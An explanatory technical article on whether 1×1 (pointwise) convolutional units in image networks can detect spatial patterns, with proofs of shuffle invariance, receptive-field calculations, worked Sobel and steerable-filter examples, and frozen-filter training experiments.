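# Can 1×1 Convolutional Units Detect Spatial Patterns, and How Should They Be Interpreted?

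## What a 1×1 convolution computes, and two meanings of "detecting a spatial pattern"

A convolutional neural network is a type of neural network used mostly for images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which uses learned weights to compute new grids of numbers from the previous layer's grids. Most of these layers are convolutions, which compute each output value as a weighted sum of the values in a small window of positions. In a 1×1 convolution, or pointwise convolution, the window covers only one position, so the sum includes no values from neighbouring positions.

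Edges and textures consist of differences between neighbouring points, which a 1×1 convolution cannot compare in its own input. Researchers who examine trained networks nevertheless find 1×1 units that respond to edges. Whether these facts conflict depends on whether "pattern" refers to a pattern in the layer's input or in the original image.

### Channels, kernels and units

A colour image enters the network as three grids of equal size, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Later layers often have hundreds of channels. Each of these maps a quantity that the previous layer computed, rather than a colour, with one value per position.

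A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across a channel. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 kernel applied to a greyscale image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is zero over a uniform patch of grey and large over a boundary with dark pixels on the left and bright ones on the right. The output is a map of where such edges lie, so this kernel is a simple detector of a spatial pattern. A convolution with a kernel wider than one position, like this one, is called a spatial convolution.

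When the input has several channels, the kernel has a separate slice for each, and the layer adds the results over all the slices. The layer has one complete kernel for each output channel. The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the shape of the full set of kernels as output channels × input channels × kernel height × kernel width. A unit is one output channel together with the kernel that produces it. With 64 input channels, a 3×3 unit has 576 weights and a 1×1 unit has 64.

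The layer usually then adds a constant, the bias, to the sum and applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, a 1×1 layer and the convolution next to it could be combined into a single convolution.

### The formula and a small example

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, write the general convolution as a sum over input channels, with each kernel slice sliding over its own channel. When the kernel is 1×1, each slice shrinks to a single number and the sliding operation becomes ordinary multiplication. With the bias and ReLU included, the value of output channel *i* at position *p* is

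$$y(i,p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j} W(i,j)\,x(j,p)+b(i)\Big)$$

where *x(j,p)* is the value of input channel *j* at position *p*, *W(i,j)* is the weight from input channel *j* to output *i*, and *b(i)* is the bias. The same *p* stands on both sides. A 3×3 convolution would need a second sum, over the nine offsets from *p*, and that sum is what is missing here.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a 1×1 convolutional layer as a small fully connected network applied separately at every pixel, with the same weights each time. The chapter's code implements this by flattening each channel's grid into a row, multiplying the stack of rows by the weight matrix, and reshaping the result back into grids.

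Consider three input channels on a 2×2 grid and a single 1×1 unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Weighted sum plus bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 + 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 + 0 − 4 − 1 = −4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

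Every row of the table stands alone. Changing the 5 in the top right corner would alter the output there and nowhere else.

### Where the layer came from

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) introduced the 1×1 convolution in *Network In Network* to recognise more in each image patch. They objected that an ordinary convolutional filter is a linear model of the patch, so it can separate instances of a concept from everything else only when a flat boundary divides them. They replaced the filter with a small multilayer network that slides over the image. Its first layer is a normal convolution. Each later layer takes as input only the previous layer's outputs at the same position, so it is a 1×1 convolution, with its own bias and ReLU. Lin and colleagues called this operation "cross channel parametric pooling" and noted that it is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution.

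On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified 10.41% of the test images, against 11.68% for the best earlier method in their comparison without data augmentation. The 1×1 layers don't account for all of that gain, because the network also averaged its final maps instead of using fully connected layers. When fully connected layers with dropout, a regularisation technique, replaced the averaging, the error was 10.88%.

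A year later, *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which later work also calls InceptionV1. The network uses 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions at many stages. These take a lot of computation when the input has many channels, so a 1×1 layer first reduces the number of channels. In the first of the network's repeated modules, the input has 192 channels. One 1×1 layer reduces these to 96 before a 3×3 convolution, and another reduces them to 16 before a 5×5 convolution. The same module also has 64 other 1×1 units whose outputs go straight to the next stage, with no spatial convolution after them inside the module. Both kinds of unit are called "1×1", although their roles are quite different.

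He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, put one 1×1 layer before the spatial convolution and another after it. In an early block of their ResNet-50 network, the first 1×1 layer typically reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and the second 1×1 layer restores the number to 256. This arrangement is called a bottleneck, with the first 1×1 layer as its reducing layer and the second as its expanding layer. He and colleagues adopted the design because they were concerned about training time. As a result, 32 of the 50 layers counted in the network's name are 1×1 convolutions.

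Depthwise separable convolution fully separates spatial processing from the combination of channels. A spatial filter runs over each channel separately, and a 1×1 convolution then combines the results. These operations are usually called spatial mixing and channel mixing. *Xception* (Chollet, 2016) traces the idea to Laurent Sifre's work at Google Brain in 2013, and builds a whole network on the hypothesis that relations between channels and relations between positions can be handled entirely separately. On the ImageNet photograph collection, this network slightly outperformed Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet that has nearly the same number of parameters as Chollet's network. This is decent evidence that the separation does little harm to performance, but it doesn't show what the individual units do.

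In networks of this kind, the 1×1 layers do most of the computation and hold most of the learned parameters, so an interpretation that ignores them leaves out most of the model. In *MobileNets*, a family of small models for phones, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) counted 94.86% of the multiplications and additions and 74.59% of the parameters in the 1×1 layers. The depthwise 3×3 filters, which do nearly all the spatial mixing, held 1.06% of the parameters. Howard and colleagues also note that a depthwise filter processes only one channel and does not combine channels to create new features. The follow-up, *MobileNetV2* (2018), describes the 1×1 layer as "responsible for building new features".

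### The channel-mixer argument

The argument for setting 1×1 units aside when looking for spatial patterns is correct on its own terms. Dive into Deep Learning says that because its window is minimal, the 1×1 convolution "loses the ability of larger convolutional layers to recognize patterns" made up of interactions among adjacent elements. All of its computation takes place along the channel dimension. On this view, the layer only mixes channels, so searching for edge detectors among its units would be a category mistake.

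But the elements in that sentence are elements of the layer's input, which are pixels only if the layer sits directly on the image. In the networks above, it almost never does. A few paragraphs away, the same chapter warns against assuming that each channel is a separate detector, and suggests that "some direction in channel space corresponds to detecting edges". A direction in channel space is a list of weights, one per channel, and a 1×1 unit has exactly such a list.

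### Two questions in one phrase

"Can a 1×1 unit detect a spatial pattern?" can mean either of the following.

- Can the unit detect an arrangement of values in its layer's input, for instance a high value in channel 3 at one position together with a low value one step to the right?
- Can the unit detect an arrangement of pixels in the original image?

A single 1×1 layer cannot detect a spatial pattern in its input, as the formula suggests and the next section proves. Whether it can detect one in the image depends on what its input channels carry.

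For example, suppose the three input channels of the unit in the table are red, green and blue. Its output is then high where red and green together outweigh blue, so the unit is a crude detector of yellowish pixels. Scrambling the pixels scrambles the outputs in the same way but doesn't change their values, so the unit detects no spatial pattern in either sense.

Now suppose the same twelve numbers came out of a 3×3 convolution. Let channel 1 respond to vertical edges with the bright side on the left, channel 2 to vertical edges with the bright side on the right, and channel 3 to horizontal edges. The weights are still 1, 1 and −1, and the four outputs still 2, 3, 0 and 1. But the 3 in the top right corner now indicates a vertical edge in the image, and it would disappear if someone shuffled the pixels around that point. The 3×3 layer compared neighbouring pixels and stored the result in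 the channels at that position, and the 1×1 unit only combined those channels.

The two examples differ in their receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect a unit's value at one position. This is different from the size of the unit's own kernel. The receptive field is one pixel in the colour example and 3×3 in the edge example, and it grows quickly in a real network. The first 1×1 layer in GoogLeNet comes after a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, so each of its values depends on an 11×11 patch of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues relied on this when they designed the network. They assumed that every unit in an earlier layer corresponds to some region of the image, and reasoned that where many correlated units share one region, a 1×1 layer is enough to group them.

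A unit with a weight of 1 on a single edge channel and 0 on all the others would respond to edges, which is enough for a yes to the question about the image, but it would only be copying what the layer below detects. A more demanding test is whether the unit responds to something that none of its input channels picks out alone. The toy unit passes this test in a modest way. Channel 1 is zero at the top right and channel 2 is zero at the top left, but the unit is active at both, so it responds to vertical edges regardless of which side is bright. Whether trained 1×1 units do anything comparable is an empirical question.

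### How researchers work out what a unit responds to

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and changes it in gradient steps until it strongly activates the chosen unit. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise that also excites the unit, so practitioners add constraints that favour more natural images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applies this method to GoogLeNet, argues that the method separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause.

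It also helps to collect the real photographs from the dataset that activate the unit most, because they can expose errors in interpreting a single optimised image. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the first optimised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of optimised images pointed to fur texture. The photographs were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

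Reading weights means inspecting a unit's connections directly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 and found that the positive weights from earlier curve detectors were arranged along the shape of the curve. A 1×1 unit's weights have no spatial layout to inspect, because there is only one per input channel. They are easy to interpret if someone already knows what those channels respond to, and close to meaningless otherwise.

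Optimised images and photographs show how a unit responds to the image, with every lower layer included, whereas the weights of a 1×1 layer describe only what that layer does to its own input. A unit that is a channel mixer according to its weights may therefore also be correctly described as an edge detector, based on the images it responds to.

None of this works for some units because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example from Olah and colleagues is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which share no subtle property. Such units also make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them represents 25 possible relations, too many to consider individually.

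## What the mathematics allows and rules out

Some limits on 1×1 units hold for every setting of their weights, so training cannot remove them. The main one concerns the spatial arrangement of the layer's own input, and it has a short proof.

### The shuffling argument

Take the layer's input, cut it up into its positions, and lay the positions out again in some other order, keeping all the channel values of each position together. Let σ(*p*) be the old position of whatever now sits at *p*. The shuffled input is *x′(j,p) = x(j,σ(p))*, and the formula for a 1×1 layer gives

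$$y'(i,p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j} W(i,j)\,x(j,\sigma(p))+b(i)\Big)=y(i,\sigma(p))$$

If the spatial positions of the input to a 1×1 convolution followed by a ReLU are shuffled, the output is shuffled in the same way. This is true for any weights and bias, and it remains true if the ReLU is replaced by any other function that acts on each value separately. It is also true for a stack of 1×1 layers, because each layer passes the same shuffle to the next.

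If the positions in a 1×1 unit's input are shuffled, its output values move to different places but don't change, so their maximum and average stay the same. A network that consisted entirely of 1×1 layers, took pixels as its input and averaged its final maps over all positions would therefore give a chessboard the same scores as a picture with all the black squares on the left and all the white ones on the right.

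A 3×3 kernel for vertical edges fails this test. On the picture that is half black and half white, it produces one line of high values. After a random shuffle of the pixels, white pixels lie to the right of black ones all over the picture, so high values appear throughout the output.

The argument requires the channels to move together. If channel 1 stays in place while channel 2 moves, the unit combines different values at each position, and its outputs change. So a 1×1 unit responds to which values occur together at a position, but not to where that position is. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey, 2025) similarly defines strict channel mixing as an operation that works on each position independently.

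### What a 1×1 layer inherits

For patterns in the image, the relevant limit is the receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width. Number the layers from 1 to *L*, starting at the image. Let *k* be a layer's kernel size and *s* its stride, the number of positions that the kernel moves at each step. Then

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

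Each layer adds its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it.

The derivation works backwards from a single output value. Suppose that value depends on *r* adjacent values in the output of some layer. The first of these depends on *k* values in the layer's input. The kernel moves *s* positions for each of the other *r* − 1, so all *r* values together depend on a stretch of *k + s(r − 1)* input values. Repeating this step for each earlier layer, back to the image, gives the formula.

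For a 1×1 layer, *k* − 1 is zero, so its term disappears whatever the strides, but the terms of the earlier layers remain. The first few layers of GoogLeNet are an example.

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Width added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 7 | 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 11 |
| 1×1 convolution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 |
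| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 27 |
| 1×1 units in the first module | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27 |

The 5×5 convolution in the first module adds another 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, making its receptive field 59 pixels wide. GoogLeNet stacks the outputs of a module's parallel branches as channels, so a 1×1 unit in the second module combines channels with different receptive fields. When the centres of these receptive fields line up, the unit's receptive field is as wide as the widest of them, which here is 59 pixels.

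A 1×1 layer with a stride above 1 still adds no width of its own to the receptive field, but it skips positions. The receptive field of a later unit can then contain values that the unit never uses, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* calls "holes".

The formula gives an upper bound on the region that matters, and often overestimates it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels' influence on a unit follows a bell curve and that only a fraction of the theoretical region has a real effect. A 1×1 unit also inherits this pattern.

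### Combining filters

The receptive field limits which pixels can affect a 1×1 unit, but not what the unit can compute from them. In the simplest case, a 1×1 layer directly follows a spatial convolution. Gavrikov and Keuper prove that the two layers are then equivalent to one spatial convolution, whose filters are linear combinations of the original filters with the 1×1 weights as coefficients.

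To prove it, let *K(j,c,d)* be the weight of spatial filter *j* on input channel *c* at offset *d* from the current position. The 1×1 layer then computes

$$y(i,p)=\sum_{j}W(i,j)\sum_{c,d}K(j,c,d)\,x(c,p+d)=\sum_{c,d}\Big(\sum_{j}W(i,j)\,K(j,c,d)\Big)x(c,p+d)$$

The second step only changes the order of addition. The expression in the large brackets doesn't depend on *p*, so it is a fixed weight for each channel and offset, and these weights form a spatial kernel. Biases merge into a single constant.

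Trained networks usually have normalization or activation functions between convolutions, and Gavrikov and Keuper note that both interfere with the linear combination. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales each channel, is fairly harmless in a finished network because it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. These numbers can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, but a ReLU, a common activation function, can't be.

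The lemma helps us interpret a 1×1 unit's weights, because the weighted sum of the kernels below the unit is itself a kernel we can view. This kernel is an example of expanded weights, the product of the weights of successive layers. Expanded weights are exact here because no nonlinearity lies between the layers, and only approximate when one does.

The lemma also means that without a nonlinearity the extra layer makes no new detector possible. It only changes which layer holds the weights.

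### A diagonal edge from two straight ones

The Sobel kernels are a standard pair of small edge filters in image processing. One responds to vertical edges and the other to horizontal edges:

$$G_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a 3×3 layer computes these two channels and a 1×1 unit adds them with weights of 1 and 1. By the lemma, the unit is equivalent to a single filter with the kernel

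$$G_x+G_y=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2&0\\-2&0&2\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This kernel has negative weights in the upper left and positive weights in the lower right, so it responds most to a diagonal edge. The table gives the responses to four patches, each with three bright pixels of value 1 and six dark pixels of value 0.

| Patch | Gx | Gy | 1×1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, right column bright | 4 | 0 | 4 |
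| Horizontal edge, bottom row bright | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Diagonal edge, lower right corner bright | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Diagonal edge, lower left corner bright | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Each input channel responds more strongly to its own straight edge than to the diagonal, but the 1×1 unit that combines them responds more strongly to the diagonal than to either straight edge.

It is an imperfect detector, though, because its output also depends on contrast. A bias of −4 followed by a ReLU would reduce the output to 0 on both straight edges and leave 2 on the diagonal. But a vertical edge with twice the contrast would then give 8 − 4 = 4, more than the diagonal's 2. The threshold works only if all edges have about the same contrast.

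### Steerable filters

The same method works for every angle. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, showed how to make a filter of any orientation from linear combinations of a few basis filters. Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, begins with a Gaussian, a smooth round bump, and takes its derivative in the horizontal and the vertical direction. The derivative at any angle θ is then

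$$G^{\theta}=\cos\theta\;G^{0^\circ}+\sin\theta\;G^{90^\circ}$$

Because convolution is linear, the filtered images combine with the same two coefficients as the filters. A 1×1 unit that takes the two filtered images as channels, with weights cos θ and sin θ, therefore computes the response at any angle θ without filtering the image again.

The Sobel example is an exact instance of this. The function *x*·2^(2 − *x*² − *y*²) is proportional to the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian, and its values at the nine points where *x* and *y* are −1, 0 or 1 are the entries of Gx. Swapping *x* and *y* gives Gy. Weighting Gx and Gy by 1 and 1 therefore gives the same derivative at 45°, scaled by √2, and weights of ½ and √3/2 would give it at 60°. The steering remains exact on this coarse grid because, as Freeman points out, a sampled steerable filter steers exactly as the continuous one does.

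Freeman also gives the minimum number of basis filters needed to produce a filter at every orientation. It equals the number of frequencies in the filter's values around a circle about its centre, counting positive and negative frequencies separately. The first derivative of a Gaussian needs two basis filters. The second derivative needs three, for instance copies at 0°, 60° and 120°, and a narrower profile that follows cos³θ needs four. A 1×1 layer can therefore produce any of these filters at every orientation from a few channels, but no choice of weights can do this with fewer channels than the minimum.

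Unlike a 1×1 layer, Freeman's architecture can vary its coefficients from place to place, so one filter can change orientation to follow a curve around an image. A 1×1 unit has the same weights everywhere, which fix its orientation, so a network needs a separate unit for each orientation.

### What a ReLU between the layers adds

So far, a well-chosen spatial convolution could have replaced the whole construction. This changes once a ReLU separates the two layers.

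Gx gives 4 for a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, and −4 for its photographic negative, which has the bright side on the left. One might naturally want a detector that gives 4 for both.

No single linear edge filter can give a response of 4 to both a patch and its negative. An edge filter should give zero on a uniform patch of any brightness, so its weights must sum to zero. A patch and its negative add up to a uniform patch, so by linearity their responses must add up to zero and can't both be 4. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the filter doesn't help, because if one of the two patches gives a higher value than a uniform patch before the ReLU, the other gives a lower value by the same amount.

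Now suppose the 3×3 layer has two channels, with kernels Gx and −Gx, each followed by a ReLU. The first edge gives (4, 0) and its negative gives (0, 4), so a 1×1 unit with weights of 1 and 1 outputs 4 for both. This response depends entirely on the ReLUs, because without them the lemma would apply, the combined kernel would be Gx − Gx = 0, and the unit would output 0 for every image.

Negative weights make the detector more selective. Add two more channels for Gy and −Gy, also rectified, and give each a weight of −1.

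| Patch | Rectified Gx and −Gx | Weights 1 and 1 | With the Gy channels subtracted, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, bright on the right | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Horizontal edge, bright below | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge, lower right bright | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge, lower left bright | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The unit in the last column responds to vertical edges of either polarity and to none of the other patches. Doubling the contrast doubles the 4s and leaves the zeros at zero, so this unit doesn't have the diagonal detector's threshold problem.

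A spatial convolution with a ReLU, followed by a 1×1 layer, is a small neural network with one hidden layer, applied to every patch. By the universal approximation theorem, it can approximate any continuous function of the patch as closely as desired if the spatial convolution has enough channels. Lin and colleagues replaced the linear filter with a small network for essentially this reason. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't give the number of channels needed for a particular pattern.

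### The energy model of complex cells

Vision scientists had used the same two-stage design long before. In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) modelled how people perceive movement, starting with linear filters oriented in space and time. They faced the polarity problem, because a black bar and a white bar that move in the same way produce inverted responses. A linear filter's response to a moving striped pattern also swings between positive and negative as the stripes pass, even when the motion is steady.

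They solved this by using two filters a quarter of a cycle out of phase, called a quadrature pair, and adding the squares of their outputs. If the stripes are at phase φ, the filters give *A* cos φ and *A* sin φ, and the sum of the squares is *A*² at every phase. The result is also the same for a black-to-white edge as for a white-to-black one. Adelson and Bergen compare this with the behaviour of many complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge or bar of a certain orientation largely regardless of its exact position.

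The final addition in the energy model combines two values at one position with fixed weights, so a 1×1 unit could do it. The main difference is that the energy model squares its inputs, while the network applies a ReLU. The rectified Gx pair solves only the polarity problem, since its sum *A*|cos φ| still drops to zero twice in every cycle. Adding a second rectified pair, a quarter of a cycle out of phase, gives *A*(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), which varies only between *A* and about 1.41*A*. With four rectified channels, a 1×1 unit can therefore come fairly close to a complex cell. Researchers have found such units in InceptionV1 and call them complex Gabor units.

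Covering all orientations takes more channels. Freeman's quadrature pair needed seven basis filters to steer to any angle, three for one member and four for the other.

### Nine shifted copies

The spatial layer contains edge filters in the examples above, but it could instead just make nine copies of a greyscale image, one for each offset in a 3×3 window, and shift each copy so that the pixel at its offset lands on the current position. With the copies stacked as nine channels, every position holds its own pixel value and those of its eight neighbours. A 1×1 unit with the weights −1, 0, 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, 0, 1 then computes exactly Gx.

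The same construction works for every 3×3 convolution. With *C* input channels, define the shifted channels by *s(c,d,p) = x(c,p+d)*. Then

$$y(i,p)=\sum_{c,d}K(i,c,d)\,x(c,p+d)=\sum_{c,d}K(i,c,d)\,s(c,d,p)$$

The right-hand side is a 1×1 convolution over 9*C* channels, with the original kernel's weights in an unchanged form.

Engineers have built networks on this principle. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the shift as a depthwise convolution whose kernel contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it needs no learned parameters and no arithmetic. A *k*×*k* window allows *k*² different shifts, and with at least *k*² channels, the shifts can bring values from the whole window to each position. To save memory, this version shifts each channel in only one direction instead of copying it nine times, so one such layer doesn't reproduce every 3×3 convolution. Even so, Wu, Wan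 and colleagues (2017), in *Shift*, improved the accuracy of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% fewer parameters by replacing their 3×3 convolutions with modules made of shifts and 1×1 convolutions.

In such a network, the 1×1 layer detects the edge. It subtracts dark from bright and holds every weight that distinguishes a vertical edge from a horizontal one. The shift compares nothing, since each of its outputs is a copy of one input value. The 1×1 units are therefore the only edge detectors at that stage, even though they work by mixing channels. The shuffling argument still applies to them, because rearranging the positions of all nine stacked copies in the same way rearranges the outputs to match. The units can compare neighbouring pixels only because the shift has already brought those pixels to one position.

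In the opposite case, a unit copies a finished edge channel, and the layer below does all the edge detection. The diagonal Sobel unit falls between the two, because the 3×3 layer compares neighbouring values and the 1×1 weights set the angle.

When no nonlinearity separates the spatial layer from the 1×1 layer, there is no unique way to divide credit for detecting a pattern between them. Multiplying the spatial filters by any invertible matrix and the 1×1 weights by its inverse can change the weights in both layers without changing the function the network computes. A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom. Comparing the unit with its input channels, as with the toy unit earlier, is more useful. By that measure, a unit fed by shifted pixels adds nearly all of the selectivity for the pattern.

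### The limits of reach

In the linear case, a 1×1 unit can produce only kernels that are weighted sums of the filters below it. A 3×3 kernel on one channel has nine weights, so producing every such kernel takes nine linearly independent filters. Nine random filters are practically certain to be independent, which is why sufficiently many random filters can be combined into any filter, as Gavrikov and Keuper say. The next section covers how accurate networks with frozen random filters are in practice.

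An ordinary convolution with many input channels needs more filters to reach every kernel. With 64 input channels, it would take 576 linearly independent 3×3 filters, one for each weight in a kernel. A layer with 64 filters spans at most 64 of those 576 dimensions. If a 1×1 layer with 256 units follows without a ReLU in between, all 256 of the resulting kernels lie in that same subspace.

Poorly chosen spatial filters can leave channel mixing with very little to combine. Cazenavette and colleagues tested several kinds of fixed spatial filter in networks that learned only the channel mixing. Box filters, which average the whole window, did much worse than random ones, and any weighted sum of box filters on one channel is another box filter. Identity filters, which copy the current position, failed catastrophically, as expected from the shuffling argument, because they bring in nothing from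 neighbouring positions.

A third result is harder to explain by span. Accuracy also dropped sharply when every input channel received the same nine random kernels, although nine linearly independent kernels per channel span all the 3×3 kernels whether or not the channels share them. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to correlation between the filters. Training evidently doesn't always find a kernel, even when the span includes it.

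A ReLU relaxes the limit set by the span, but it can't restore information that the channels have lost. Suppose a 1×1 unit's only inputs are Gx and Gy, and the patch is a single bright pixel at the centre of a dark window. Both kernels have a zero at the centre, so both channels are zero, as they are for a uniform patch. Any later computation that uses only that position must therefore give the same answer for both patches. A later spatial layer could still find the dot, because Gx gives 2 one position to the left, but a 1×1 unit at the centre has no input from there.

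Distance imposes a similar limit. A 1×1 unit that receives only the responses of a 3×3 layer can't detect whether two bright dots on a dark background are exactly five pixels apart, because no 3×3 window contains both dots. If a second picture has the dots fifty pixels apart, and the dots are well away from the borders in both pictures, every window around a dot in one picture has an identical counterpart in the other, and all the remaining windows are dark. The 3×3 layer therefore produces the same collection of channel values for both pictures, and so does any stack of 1×1 layers after it, whatever its weights and nonlinearities. Averaging the outputs over the picture or taking their maximum can't separate the two pictures either. The dots and the gap between them span six pixels, so a network of 3×3 layers with stride 1 needs three layers, which give a receptive field of seven pixels,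 before a 1×1 unit can respond to the pair.

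## Experiments that train only the 1×1 layers

Suitable 1×1 weights can combine the outputs of a few fixed spatial filters to detect many patterns, but training may not find those weights. To test this, researchers have frozen the spatial filters at their random starting values, trained the rest of the network, and measured its accuracy. Because the spatial filters aren't trained, whatever the network learns about spatial patterns must be in its other weights.

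### Standard networks with frozen filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) ran this test on standard image classifiers in *Rethinking 1×1 Convolutions*, the first version of the paper they later retitled *The Power of Linear Combinations*. They froze the weights of every spatial convolution and trained everything else, including the 1×1 layers, the batch normalization and the final classifier.

On CIFAR-10, training only the 1×1 layers of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide version of ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 gave accuracy 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points lower than full training. ResNet-14, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-34 lost at least 16 points. The networks with small losses all have a 1×1 layer after each spatial convolution in their blocks. The others have 1×1 layers only in some of their skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions.

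The same split appeared on ImageNet, with larger losses. Each figure below is the accuracy in a single training run.

| Network | 1×1 layer after the spatial one | Frozen filters | Fully trained | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 36.54% | 71.88% | 35.34 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 74.45% | 79.50% | 5.05 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 75.66% | 79.78% | 4.12 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Yes | 76.60% | 79.81% | 3.21 |
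| Wide ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.70% | 80.09% | 3.39 |
| MobileNet v2 | Yes | 66.34% | 71.69% | 5.35 |
| MobileNet v3 | Yes | 68.41% | 76.60% | 8.19 |

Gavrikov and Keuper explain the split with the linear-combination lemma. They argue that the 1×1 layers can combine random filters to approximate the filters that ordinary training would produce. This explanation can only be approximately right for these networks, because they have batch normalization and a ReLU between the spatial convolution and the 1×1 layer.

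A simpler explanation is also possible: ResNet-18 may do badly because it has so few weights left to train. Going by the standard layer sizes, freezing the filters leaves only about 0.7 million of its 11.7 million weights trainable, and most of those 0.7 million are in the final classifier. A frozen ResNet-50 still has 14.2 million trainable weights out of 25.6 million, which is more than an entire ResNet-18.

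The loss in accuracy also depends on what the frozen filters are, not just on how many weights are frozen. MobileNet v2's spatial filters hold less than 2% of its weights, yet freezing them reduced accuracy about as much as in ResNet-50, where freezing removed 44% of the trainable weights.

The 1×1 layers do not account for everything the frozen networks learn. The frozen ResNet-18 has hardly any 1×1 weights, yet it reached 36.54% accuracy on a thousand classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2021) trained only the scales and offsets of batch normalization, and their networks still performed far above chance.

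### Adding 1×1 layers to the same network

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ in many ways, so Gavrikov and Keuper also added a trainable 1×1 layer after each spatial convolution in a ResNet-20, which normally has none there. There is no normalization or ReLU between the two layers. An expansion factor *E* multiplies the number of random filters, while the 1×1 layer keeps the number of outputs unchanged.

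The added layers bring extra trainable weights as well as the ability to combine filters. A 3×3 convolution with *C* input and *C* output channels has 9*C*² weights. The block that replaces it has *E*·*C* frozen random filters and *E*·*C*² trainable 1×1 weights. The block therefore has a ninth as many trainable weights as the original layer at *E* = 1, the same number at *E* = 9, and about 14 times as many at *E* = 128.

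Gavrikov and Keuper trained the modified ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at expansion factors from 1 to 128, with the spatial filters either frozen or trainable. The frozen version first matched the fully trained version at about *E* = 8. At that size, by the count above, the frozen network trains about 0.26 million weights and the fully trained one about 2.4 million. An ordinary ResNet-20 has 0.27 million. This is good evidence that 1×1 weights can substitute for trained spatial filters without needing more trained weights.

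At *E* = 128, the frozen network was slightly more accurate than the fully trained one (91.89% against 91.39%), although it trained only 4.2 million weights instead of 38.4 million. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the fully trained version overfits. But that version is a greatly enlarged ResNet-20, and an ordinary ResNet-20 does about as well. *Block Walsh-Hadamard Transform Based Binary Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists the ordinary network at 91.25% in the original work and 91.60% in a new training run. The training procedures differ, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not informative. Still, the frozen network had 15 times as many trainable weights as an ordinary ResNet-20 and was barely more accurate.

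### The same kernel in other coordinates

The break-even is expected near *E* = 9 because producing every 3×3 kernel over *C* channels takes 9*C* independent filters, and the block has *E*·*C* random ones. The block's two layers have no nonlinearity between them, so at *E* = 9 the frozen network can compute everything that an ordinary ResNet-20 can.

At *E* = 9, the 1×1 weights are the ordinary 3×3 kernel written in different coordinates. An ordinary layer stores one number for each pixel offset and input channel, and the 1×1 layer stores one number for each random pattern. The network therefore learns spatial filters in its 1×1 layer, much as a network of shifted copies does, and it is a little misleading to say that it doesn't learn them. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find good filters in these coordinates, which the lemma doesn't guarantee.

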